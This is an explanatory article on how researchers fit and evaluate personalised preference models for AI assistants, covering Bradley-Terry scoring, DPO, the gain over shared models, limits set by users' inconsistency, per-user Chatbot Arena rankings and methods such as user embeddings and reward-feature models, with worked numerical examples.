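# Testing whether learned preference models fit individual users

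## What does it mean for a preference model to fit one person?

A preference model predicts which of two outputs a person would choose. Developers of AI assistants rely on these models because nobody has managed to write a rule for what makes an answer good, while most people can say which of two answers they prefer. They collect many such choices, fit a preference model to them and use its predictions to train the assistant. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of building chatbots in the early 2020s.

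Developers usually pool the choices of many people to make a shared model, which treats all users alike. A personal model's predictions or answers depend on which user it serves. Either kind may or may not fit a given person, and "fit" can mean several things, which researchers measure in different ways.

### From choices to scores

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, six for four answers and 36 for nine. Consumer products collect choices less formally. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert shows that ChatGPT puts two answers side by side, the public site Chatbot Arena allows a tie, and some research demos record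 only a thumbs up or down. For training, almost everyone reduces these choices to a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one.

The common kind of preference model is a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a prediction:

P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

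The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It maps zero to one half, so two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning.

Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter, and the reward model scores a brisk draft 2.0 and a warm draft 1.0. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the user picks the brisk draft. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. If the user picks the brisk draft, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the user picks the warm draft, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to minimize the total penalty over all recorded choices, so a choice with a low predicted probability pushes the scores to change more than one with a high predicted probability.

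### One score for people who disagree

The formula takes the prompt and each answer as inputs, but not the person choosing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model, which in pooled data includes the chooser's identity.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) gives an example of how this affects individuals. A subjective question has two possible answers, and 51% of the audience prefer answer A while 49% prefer answer B. An assistant that always gives A leaves 49% of the people unhappy every time. One that gives each answer as often as people prefer it leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

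A reward model fit to those choices will score A above B by ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, and predict that A wins 51% of the time. That prediction is exactly right for the audience as a whole but badly off for any one member, because it implies that each person is nearly indifferent when each has a firm preference.

The same numbers could have come from an audience in which nobody has a firm view and each person picks A on 51% of occasions and B on the rest. A personal model could help only the divided audience, but researchers can't tell the two audiences apart from pooled records. They need data that record who made each choice (an anonymous number for each person is enough).

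Barreto and colleagues express the difference as an inequality. Let z(h) be the probability that user h chooses A over B, and let E stand for the average over users. Whoever must pick an answer before knowing the user can do no better than follow the average. Whoever picks after learning who the user is can follow that user's own leaning. The second policy satisfies users at least as often:

E[max(z(h), 1 − z(h))] ≥ max(E[z(h)], 1 − E[z(h)])

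For the divided audience the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.51. For the wavering audience both sides are 0.51. Most real cases presumably lie in between. Knowing the user raises the success rate only when some users choose A more than half the time and others choose it less than half the time. If half the users choose A 80% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the rate rises from 0.55 to 0.75. If the two halves choose A 80% and 60% of the time, both sides equal 0.70, because A is the better choice for every user.

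The inequality also assumes that z(h) is known exactly. A real personal model has to estimate it, often from a few choices, and a bad estimate can leave the user worse off than the average would.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model. This discards the size of the majority, so a 51/49 split in favor of A enters the training data simply as a win for A.

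With more than two answers, pooling amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data and no restrictions on its scores ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of its rivals. The count reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers come mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. To use invented numbers, suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from the other content and 20% gain 10 units from the grant information. The grant information is worth 2 units on average and the other content 0.8, but the fitted model still scores the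 other content higher.

### From scores to answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the assistant drafts several answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues tested their personal reward model this way with up to 40 drafts per prompt. The method leaves the assistant unchanged but requires generating many drafts for every answer.

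Developers can instead train the assistant further. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, so a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting point. The strength of this penalty is usually written β.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised training problem has an exact solution: the best assistant gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the score gives

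r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the trained assistant's probability for the answer and π₀ the starting assistant's. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, and what remains contains nothing except the assistant's own probabilities. Developers can therefore train the assistant on the recorded pairs directly, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Say β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implied difference in score is 0.1 × ln 4, about 0.14, and the implied chance of the choice is about 53%. An assistant trained by DPO is thus a preference model too, and researchers can score it on recorded choices like any other.

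### Predicting a user's choices

The most common test of fit is pairwise accuracy, the share of a user's recorded two-way choices that the model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 50%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as correct only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher than the rejected one. A lead of 0.04 counts the same as a lead of 4. On the 51/49 question, a shared model that favors A is 51% accurate over the whole audience, but 100% accurate for the people who prefer A and 0% accurate for those who prefer B.

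The choices used for scoring have to be ones the model has not learned from. Researchers therefore divide a user's choices into a context set, from which the model learns about that user, and a target set, on which they score it. (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) has the same division but uses the name "reference set" for the context set.)

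It also matters whether the model was trained on the person's choices. Imagine 1,000 people who have each made 50 choices. Researchers train the shared parts of a model on 40 choices from each of 800 people, who are called seen users, and hold back the other ten. If the model predicts the held-back choices well, it generalises to new questions from known people, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. The other 200 people are unseen users. For each of them, the model gets a small context set of perhaps ten choices, adapts to it (in many methods by fitting a few numbers that represent the user) and then predicts the remaining 40. Predicting these well is inter-user generalisation, or generalisation to new people. A product that gains customers after training needs this ability, and how well a model can acquire it depends partly on how many different people supplied the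 training data.

A shared model can also do well on new people, though in a weaker sense. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their contractors, the models predicted 72.4% of those contractors' choices and 69.6% of the remaining fifth's. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models predicted a contractor's choices roughly as well as another contractor would have. The models could predict the new contractors' choices because the contractors had tastes in common, but the models had no way to represent how any one contractor differed from the rest.

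### Producing answers the user prefers

A preference model can predict a person's choices well and still be a poor guide for an assistant. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The answers in the recorded pairs often come from other systems, and the assistant may write quite different ones.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the reason mathematically, for a simplified form of reinforcement learning. A wrong score for an answer that the assistant almost never writes has almost no effect on training. Too low a score for a mediocre answer can even help, since training may otherwise stall around that answer and never reach a better one. Pairwise accuracy counts all these errors equally. The paper's measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually tracked the trained assistant's quality better than plain accuracy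 did, though the correlation could still be weak.

High accuracy on a user's recorded choices is indirect evidence that the user will like what the assistant writes. The direct test is to generate answers from different systems and ask the user which they prefer, preferably without revealing which system wrote which. Researchers usually report the result as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the user prefers one system's answer to another's.

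### Doing better than a shared model

People share many preferences, so a model can achieve a high accuracy or win rate by learning only what they have in common. Showing that it fits one person requires comparing it with a shared model trained on the same data.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reports such a comparison for both prediction and output. Given fewer than ten answers from a new user, its personal model predicted choices 10–15% better than a single reward function trained across users, as measured by AUC-ROC (how well scores separate chosen from rejected responses). Its outputs also had a win rate around 10% higher on PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries.

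Other results are less encouraging, and one shows that a gain over an off-the-shelf reward model need not come from personalisation. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, fitted a model in which each user's score is the sum of a population part and a personal part. They used 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset that records who made each choice. The model predicted held-out choices with about 67% accuracy, three percentage points above the off-the-shelf reward model it was built on. But setting every personal part to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so almost all of the gain came from learning what the 200 users had in common.

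In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when people judged the answers themselves. They brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants for blind conversations with four assistants. The participants preferred the assistant trained on their own earlier ratings to a generic one, but it had only a small lead over one trained on everyone's pooled ratings.

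## How much could a personal model gain over a shared one?

The small lead of the personal assistant in PRISM-X could mean that the method learned too little about each person, or that there was little to gain. To tell which, researchers need to know the headroom, the gap between the best accuracy a shared model could reach and the best a personal model could. This gap depends on how much people disagree and how consistent each person is.

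### A worked example

Suppose a question has two answers, and 60% of people prefer A while 40% prefer B. Suppose also that everyone picks the answer they don't prefer 20% of the time, through haste, a misreading or a passing mood.

A shared model does best by always predicting A. It is right when someone who prefers A chooses A (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) and when someone who prefers B chooses A by mistake (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08), so its accuracy is 56%. The best personal model predicts the answer each person prefers. It is wrong only when the person chooses by mistake, so its accuracy is 80%, which is 24 percentage points higher.

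If 90% of people prefer A, the shared model scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The personal model still scores 80%, so its possible gain shrinks to six points.

In general, if a share m of people prefer the less popular answer and everyone slips with probability e, then

headroom = m × (1 − 2e)

Because the two factors multiply, the gain is zero if either one is zero. That happens to m when nobody disagrees, and to the bracket when people answer at random, since e is then one half, however much their underlying tastes differ. The headroom for a whole dataset is the average over all its pairs, so pairs on which everyone agrees lower it.

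The same measured gain can therefore be a large or small share of the gain that was possible. A personal model that beats a shared one by three points achieves half of the possible gain on the 90/10 question, but only an eighth on the 60/40 question.

### How much do people disagree?

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes three measures of disagreement for data in which several users judge the same pairs. A pair is contested if at least one user chose differently from the others, and strongly contested if at least 30% of the users went against the majority. The third measure is the share of a user's choices that match the majority's. Anyone below 50% counts as a minority user, because a coin flip would predict that person's choices better than the majority's choices do.

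They applied the measures to three datasets that researchers often use to test personal models.

| Dataset | Users | Contested pairs | Strongly contested pairs | Users' agreement with the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5, human | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Only TL;DR records choices made by real people. Paid annotators compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues kept the five annotators who had made the most comparisons. P-SOUPS gives its simulated users opposed preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so their near-total disagreement results from the design. In PersonalLLM, the users are eight existing reward models.

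A shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would score, for each user, exactly that user's rate of agreement with the majority. Simulated users of this kind always choose according to their preferences, so a personal model could in principle reach 100%. On P-SOUPS, the shared model would do barely better than guessing, and a personal model could gain more than 40 points for every user. On PersonalLLM, the possible gain ranges from seven points for the user who agrees with the majority most often to 67 points for the one who agrees only a third of the time.

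For the five human annotators, a personal model could gain 13 to 19 points over a shared one if they never made mistakes. People do make mistakes, but nobody knows how often these five did because the dataset has no repeated choices. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%. If 90% is the limit for a personal model, the possible gain falls to three to nine points. Their experimental results fit this pattern, with personal models gaining the most on P-SOUPS and very little on TL;DR.

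All three measures depend on the number of users, so comparisons between datasets are rough. Adding a user can raise the share of contested pairs but not lower it. With eight users, three must dissent before a pair counts as strongly contested. In PersonalLLM, 87% of pairs are contested but only 16% are strongly contested, so on most pairs just one or two of the eight users dissented. In a small group, each person's own vote also counts toward the majority. Five people choosing at random would each match their group's majority about 69% of the time. The 81–87% for TL;DR may therefore overstate how well the majority of a larger group would predict each annotator's choices, and the possible gain from a personal model could be somewhat larger.

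### The "magic barrier"

The idea that people's inconsistency limits accuracy comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. According to *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004), Hill, Stead and colleagues showed in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (1995) that users give inconsistent ratings when they rate the same film at different times. By 2004, many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 on a five-point scale, and older ones did about as well when properly tuned. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* speculated that the field was nearing a "magic barrier", where the natural variability of ratings prevents further progress.

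In *Users and Noise*, Said, Jain and colleagues (2012) expressed the barrier mathematically by modelling each rating as the person's average rating for that film plus random noise. Even a recommender that knew every average exactly would still be wrong by the amount of the noise, so the typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is the smallest typical error any recommender can achieve. To estimate this minimum, they asked users of a commercial film site to rate films they had rated before. Two ratings per film are enough, since the squared difference between two independent ratings is, on average, twice the variance of the noise.

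With two-way choices, as the next study illustrates, asking twice tells researchers less.

### Asking the same people three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that draw on stored personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it only "slightly better".

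A model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate, which measures how often a person's earlier choice matches their later one. A retest compares two noisy answers, while a model can predict the answer the person leans towards without adding noise of its own. The paper comes close to treating the retest rate as an upper limit when it describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%.

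How much more often depends on how the wavering is spread over the pairs. Suppose that on a given pair a person picks the answer they lean towards with probability a, which is at least one half. Suppose also that the two sittings are independent draws with the same probabilities. The choices match if the person follows the leaning both times or goes against it both times, so the retest rate r is

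r = a² + (1 − a)²

No model can do better than predict the leaning, which is right with probability a. If a is the same for every pair, solving the equation gives

a = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

For r = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and a is 0.8. The worked example's 20% slip rate was invented, but it implies exactly the retest rate these ten people showed.

Suppose instead that people have firm views on 36% of pairs and no view on the other 64%. They repeat every firm choice and, by chance, half of the others, so r is again 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68. This time the best model also scores 68%, because it can only guess on the pairs where the person has no view.

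These two cases are the extremes. On any single pair, a exceeds the chance of a match by (2a − 1)(1 − a), which is never negative, so the best accuracy can't be lower than the retest rate. And because a² + (1 − a)² curves upwards as a rises, uneven wavering always gives a higher retest rate than even wavering with the same average a. For a given r, the best accuracy is therefore highest when the wavering is even. Putting the two together:

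r ≤ best achievable accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

The limit on a model's accuracy is between 68% and 80% for all 75 repeats, between 74% and 85% for strong preferences, and between 59% and 71% for slight ones. A model with 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below the limit.

Asking people a third and fourth time would narrow the range, because the extra answers would distinguish pairs on which someone is undecided from pairs on which they occasionally make a mistake. Researchers could also have the model give probabilities and score them by squared error, as in the recommender work. Two answers per pair would then be enough to determine the limit exactly, at (1 − r)/2, or 0.16 here.

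The retest rate comes from 75 repeats, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The range is wider still because only ten people supplied the repeats. Even the narrower range, when put through the formula, gives a best achievable accuracy somewhere between 57% and 88%. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could also be chance. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) similarly argues that the barrier for film ratings has a distribution of its own, so researchers cannot reliably rank excellent systems that are close to it.

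Several features of the study also push the rate up or down:

- Participants could answer "about the same" on the second occasion, which counted as a failure to repeat the choice. A forced choice would have turned some of these answers into matches.
- Anyone who remembered their first choice may have repeated it for that reason, which would make the rate too high.
- A real change of mind within the three days would lower the rate, although a model with fresh information about the person might be able to follow the change.
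- The researchers had picked out pairs whose answers differed substantially. People would probably be less consistent on ordinary pairs, where there is less to choose between.

### Comparing people with themselves and with each other

A retest gives a limit on a personal model's accuracy. Estimating how much that model could gain over a shared one also requires a limit for the shared model. This can be found the same way, by comparing two people's answers instead of one person's answers from two sittings. If q is the rate at which two randomly chosen people agree about a pair, the best shared model has an accuracy between q and (1 + √(2q − 1))/2.

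The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the best shared model might have predicted their choices with up to about 84% accuracy. The study's reward models reached only around 70–72%, which may be well below what a shared model could do.

The difference between r and q is twice the variance, across people, in the probability of choosing A, so self-agreement exceeds agreement with others only if people have different leanings. If the two rates are equal, there is no headroom, however inconsistent people are. In the worked example, people repeat their own choices 68% of the time in both versions, while two different people agree 51% of the time when 60% prefer A and 62% of the time when 90% do.

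To compare personal and shared models, researchers would need several people to judge the same pairs and some of those people to judge them again. The memory study couldn't make this comparison because each participant saw answers to their own questions, based on their own memories. Its retest gives some indication of how well a personal model could do, but not of how much better it would do than a shared one.

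### Asking in another form

PRISM-X checks consistency in a different way. After talking to four assistants, each participant rated every conversation from 0 to 100 and ranked the assistants. Kirk and colleagues converted the ratings into a ranking and compared it with the one the participant gave. The two rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

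Across all four places, the average Kendall's tau was 0.57. Kendall's tau is the share of assistant pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, 0.57 means that 78.5% of the pairs were in the same order on average.

The 68.8% measures something different from the memory study's 68.0%, though the numbers are close. The PRISM-X participants gave both answers in one sitting, so their tastes had no time to change and memory could help them answer consistently. Mismatches must come mostly from the form of the question, carelessness or near-ties between assistants. The two answers are also clearly not independent, so the formula for the best achievable accuracy doesn't apply to them.

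A participant's apparent favourite varied with how preference was measured. Participants also stated how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each assistant, and in 72.3% of cases they bid the most for the assistant they had rated highest. Favourites inferred from which assistant they wrote to first, or from how much they wrote to each, matched their explicit judgements only about 30–39% of the time. A model fitted to one of these measures will look worse on another, even if it has learned the first perfectly.

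People's general views about AI seem steadier than their choices between particular answers. In 2023, each participant wrote a short statement of how an AI system should behave. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their statements about 22 months later, 92% agreed that what they had written still represented their preferences. When invited to revise it, 46.8% did so, changing 121 characters on average. Some only tidied the wording, while others qualified, dropped or replaced a rule. The researchers sorted the contents into 20 topics, and only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Over the same period, the share who used AI language models every day rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, so the participants' experience had changed much more than their stated principles.

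The 92% figure is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. People who see their own earlier statement have a reason to endorse it. And someone can want an honest, polite assistant for years but still waver every time they choose between two honest, polite answers. Still, the results suggest that much of the inconsistency in recorded choices comes from close calls, not from tastes that change every few days. If so, a user's old choices could stay useful for a long time, but a model would need many of them to average out the noise.

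### Do individual users rank chatbots differently?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports much larger differences between people than TL;DR would suggest. Chatbot Arena combines its visitors' votes between pairs of answers into a public ranking of AI models. The researchers ranked the models separately for each of the 115 users, out of 13,383 in a public dataset, who had voted at least 25 times. They compared each personal ranking with the overall one using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

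They did this with two scoring methods. Elo, which comes from chess, starts every model at the same score and adjusts the scores of the two models compared after each vote, with larger changes for more surprising results. The Bradley-Terry method fits all the scores at once to the whole set of votes. With Elo, the average correlation was 0.43, and individual users ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. With Bradley-Terry, the average was 0.04, which is not significantly different from zero, and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people and, based on the Bradley-Terry figures, actively misleading.

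The gap between the Elo and Bradley-Terry results is a reason for doubt, because both methods used the same votes. Each user's Elo scores came from that user's votes alone, so other users' preferences could not have influenced them. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that Bradley-Terry captures individual preferences better and Elo smooths them towards the aggregate. If a user's Elo scores partly match the overall ranking, then that user shares part of that ranking, and the Bradley-Terry fit has failed to capture it.

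Small samples are a likely cause. The dataset covers 20 models, which make 190 possible pairings, and the average user entered 59 different prompts. If the votes are spread evenly, each model appears about six times per user, or two or three times for someone with the minimum of 25 votes. A model that wins all of its few contests has no finite Bradley-Terry score unless the fit penalizes extreme values. Elo moves scores by at most 32 points per vote, which keeps them near their common starting point when there are few votes. On the full Chatbot Arena data, Bradley-Terry has the advantage. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that the site's developers adopted it for stability, because Elo scores depend heavily on the order of the votes.

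Small samples could produce disagreement even if all users had identical tastes. For a rough estimate of how much, suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (an invented figure). With six votes per model, chance gives each observed win rate an error of about 20 points, so a user's observed win rates would have a correlation of about 0.6 with the true ones, instead of 1. For a user with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.43, which matches the average the study found with Elo. Small samples could therefore explain much, and possibly nearly all, of the departure from the overall ranking.

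The study's significance tests don't settle this because they compare the correlations with zero, rather than with the correlation that people of identical tastes would show after the same number of votes. Researchers could estimate that correlation by shuffling the votes among users and ranking the models again for each artificial user. If the real users' rankings were no further from the overall ranking than the artificial users' rankings, the data would show no sign of individual taste. Researchers could also split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves produce similar rankings. Gârbacea and colleagues report neither test.

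They do offer some evidence that the differences are real. They trained a neural network to predict a user's scores for the models from the topics and style of the user's prompts. Its error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than the error from predicting the average scores for everyone. However, they measured the error on only 18 users and had chosen the network's design by its performance on the same 18, which makes the result look better than it would on new people.

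Even a real difference between users' rankings of the models may not reflect a difference in taste. Arena users write their own prompts, so someone who mostly asks for code and someone who mostly asks for poems may rank the models differently even if they agree about which code and which poems are good. A shared preference model takes the prompt as an input, so it can learn differences that come from the prompts without any information about the user.

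## How is a preference model fitted to one person?

A personal model needs an input that distinguishes one user from another, which may be an ID number, a set of past choices or a written description. Methods also differ in how much of the model they adjust for each person and how they handle new users.

### What one choice leaves open

Suppose a user picks a brisk cover letter over a warm one. The user may like short letters or dislike warm ones. Perhaps only the brisk letter mentioned the right job title, or the user clicked in a hurry. The recorded choice doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call this the problem of preference attribution. They divide the possible reasons for a choice into content (opinions, facts, recommendations) and presentation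 (style, format, length).

More choices narrow the possibilities, but users rarely supply many. Ryan and colleagues put the usual context set at 5 to 15 pairs. A two-way choice carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve a list of candidates, so ten choices can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of user. In one experiment by Barreto and colleagues, simulated users either like or dislike each of 13 features of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs, which makes 8,192 kinds. Ten choices are too few to identify a user's kind, even if the user never makes a mistake. If the user makes a mistake 20% of the time, ten choices carry at most about 2.8 bits, roughly enough to distinguish seven kinds.

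A model can predict many of a person's choices without determining their exact tastes. But to learn much from ten choices, it has to start with an estimate of how tastes usually vary, which has to come from data from other people.

### A separate model for each user

The most direct method is to train a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone, as Dong and colleagues do for a baseline. Every parameter can change, so with enough data the model could learn any taste, including one that nobody else has. This typically takes thousands of choices per user, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. A new user has no useful personal model until they have made that many choices, and the developer has to train and store a model for each person.

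A reward model with billions of parameters can fit all of a user's choices, when there are only a few, without learning the preference behind them. If the word "delighted" appears in three rejected letters and in none of the chosen ones, the model can fit those choices equally well by giving a low score to that word or to warmth in general. Other users' choices might show which explanation is more plausible, but this method doesn't use them.

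Dong and colleagues also test a simple way of pooling data across users. They put each user's ID in front of the prompt and train one reward model on everyone's data. The model can learn the preferences associated with each ID while sharing the rest of its parameters across users. But an ID that never appeared in training carries no information about that user's preferences.

### A learned embedding for each user

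In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replaced the written ID with a user embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents one user. Their method, P-RLHF, was the basis for the personal assistant that Kirk and colleagues tested on returning participants in 2026.

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers before processing it. In P-RLHF, the user embedding takes the place of ten tokens at the start of the prompt, and its numbers needn't match those of any real word. Training uses the user's ID and choices, plus any text about the user, and adjusts the embeddings and the assistant together.

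For this training, Li and colleagues extended DPO, which fits an assistant directly to recorded choices. Write π(y | x, u) for the assistant's probability of answer y when the embedding of user u precedes prompt x, and π₀ for the starting assistant. If the user chose y over y′, the implied difference in score is

m(u) = β ln[π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)] − β ln[π(y′ | x, u) / π₀(y′ | x)]

and the P-DPO loss for that choice is

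−α ln σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) ln σ(m(0))

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, computed with the user's embedding. The second term is computed on the same choice with a generic embedding, numbered 0, which is trained on every user's choices. The setting α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in their tests with simulated users.

Suppose the implied probability of the recorded choice is 60% with the user's own embedding and 45% with the generic one. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.51 + 0.5 × 0.80, or about 0.65. Training on this choice raises both probabilities, but if most other users make the opposite choice, training on their choices lowers the generic probability again. Predictions with the generic embedding therefore end up close to those of a shared model.

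The embeddings can take two main forms. In one, each user has a personal offset from the generic embedding:

e(u) = e(0) + o(u)

In the other, each user's embedding is a weighted mix of K shared ones:

e(u) = w₁(u) v₁ + w₂(u) v₂ + … + w_K(u) v_K

The second form, which Kirk and colleagues used, needs far fewer numbers. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that Li and colleagues trained on PRISM, each token is a list of 4,096 numbers, so ten tokens take 40,960. Separate offsets for 1,500 users would need about 61 million numbers. With K = 10, the shared embeddings need 409,600 numbers in total, and each user adds only ten weights. One user's choices can also improve the shared embeddings used in other users' mixes.

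New users get the generic embedding, so those with no text about them all receive the same answers. A developer could train weights for a new user while holding everything else fixed. But the embedding passes through the whole network before it affects the answer, so the fit has no simple solution and may depend on where training starts.

Li and colleagues also showed how far a learned preference can extrapolate. They took ten annotators from the TL;DR summary data and replaced their choices so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. After training, the assistant wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct, because the Bradley-Terry formula gives the shortest possible answer the highest score for a user who always picks the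 shorter one. But a real person with the same record might want summaries of about 20 words and have seen only longer ones. This is another example of the attribution problem, because both preferences would produce the same choices.

### A weighted sum of shared features

In 2025, three groups proposed nearly the same way to make fitting a new user easy. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. The other two are LoRe, from Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and PReF, the method of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. All three score an answer for user h as

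r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩ = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

Here φ is a neural network that gives each answer d feature scores, which are the same for every user, and w_h is the user's own list of d weights. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

The idea comes from recommender systems, where researchers use a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most of the table is empty, and they fill it in by assuming that every row is a mix of a few basic rows. Bose and colleagues point out that a table with a column for every possible prompt and answer would be impossibly large, so the network φ computes a column's entries as needed.

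**Why a new user is easy to fit.** Suppose the features are already trained and fixed. For a pair in which the user chose y over y′, let d = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) be the difference in features. The network can compute this list of numbers before anyone knows the user's weights. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(y chosen over y′) = σ(⟨d, w_h⟩)

This is the formula for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with d as the inputs and w_h as the coefficients. Fitting the user means finding the weights that minimize

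Σ −ln σ(⟨dᵢ, w⟩) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the user's choices and the last term, which PReF includes, penalises large weights. The function is shaped like a single bowl, so any method that keeps moving downhill reaches the same best weights wherever it starts.

In this example, the two features are brevity and warmth, and each is 1 if a letter has the quality and 0 if it doesn't. (Real learned features have no such labels.) The table gives the fitted weights after each of three choices, with λ set to 1.

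| Choice | The user picks | Difference in (brevity, warmth) | Weights fitted to all choices so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | short and cool over long and warm | (1, −1) | (0.34, −0.34) |
| 2 | short and warm over long and cool | (1, 1) | (0.67, 0) |
| 3 | warm over cool, equal length | (0, 1) | (0.68, 0.30) |

After the first choice, the fit splits the credit equally between a liking for brevity and a dislike of warmth, because that choice doesn't distinguish between them. In the second pair, the user picks the short letter even though it is the warm one, so the fit shifts the credit to brevity. The third choice shows that the user likes warmth, so the first fit had the wrong sign for that weight. If the user saw the first pair again, the model would now predict that they would pick the short, cool letter with probability σ(0.68 − 0.30), or 59%.

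The penalty is needed here to keep the weights from growing forever. Any positive weights with brevity weighted more than warmth predict all three choices correctly, and doubling them makes the predictions more confident and improves the fit.

**Choosing what to ask.** The order of pairs in the example was helpful, and PReF tries to produce such an order on purpose. It tracks which directions in the feature space earlier choices have tested, using the matrix

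H = λI + Σ σ′(⟨dᵢ, w⟩) dᵢdᵢᵀ

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and I is the identity matrix. It then asks about the pair whose difference d has the largest value of dᵀH⁻¹d, for differences of a given size. After the first choice above, H equals about 1.45 in the direction (1, −1), which the user has been asked about, and only 1 in the direction (1, 1). The next question should therefore set a short, warm letter against a long, cool one, as choice 2 does. PReF steers a language model to write answers with roughly the desired features. With questions chosen this way, it needs 10 to 20 of them per user.

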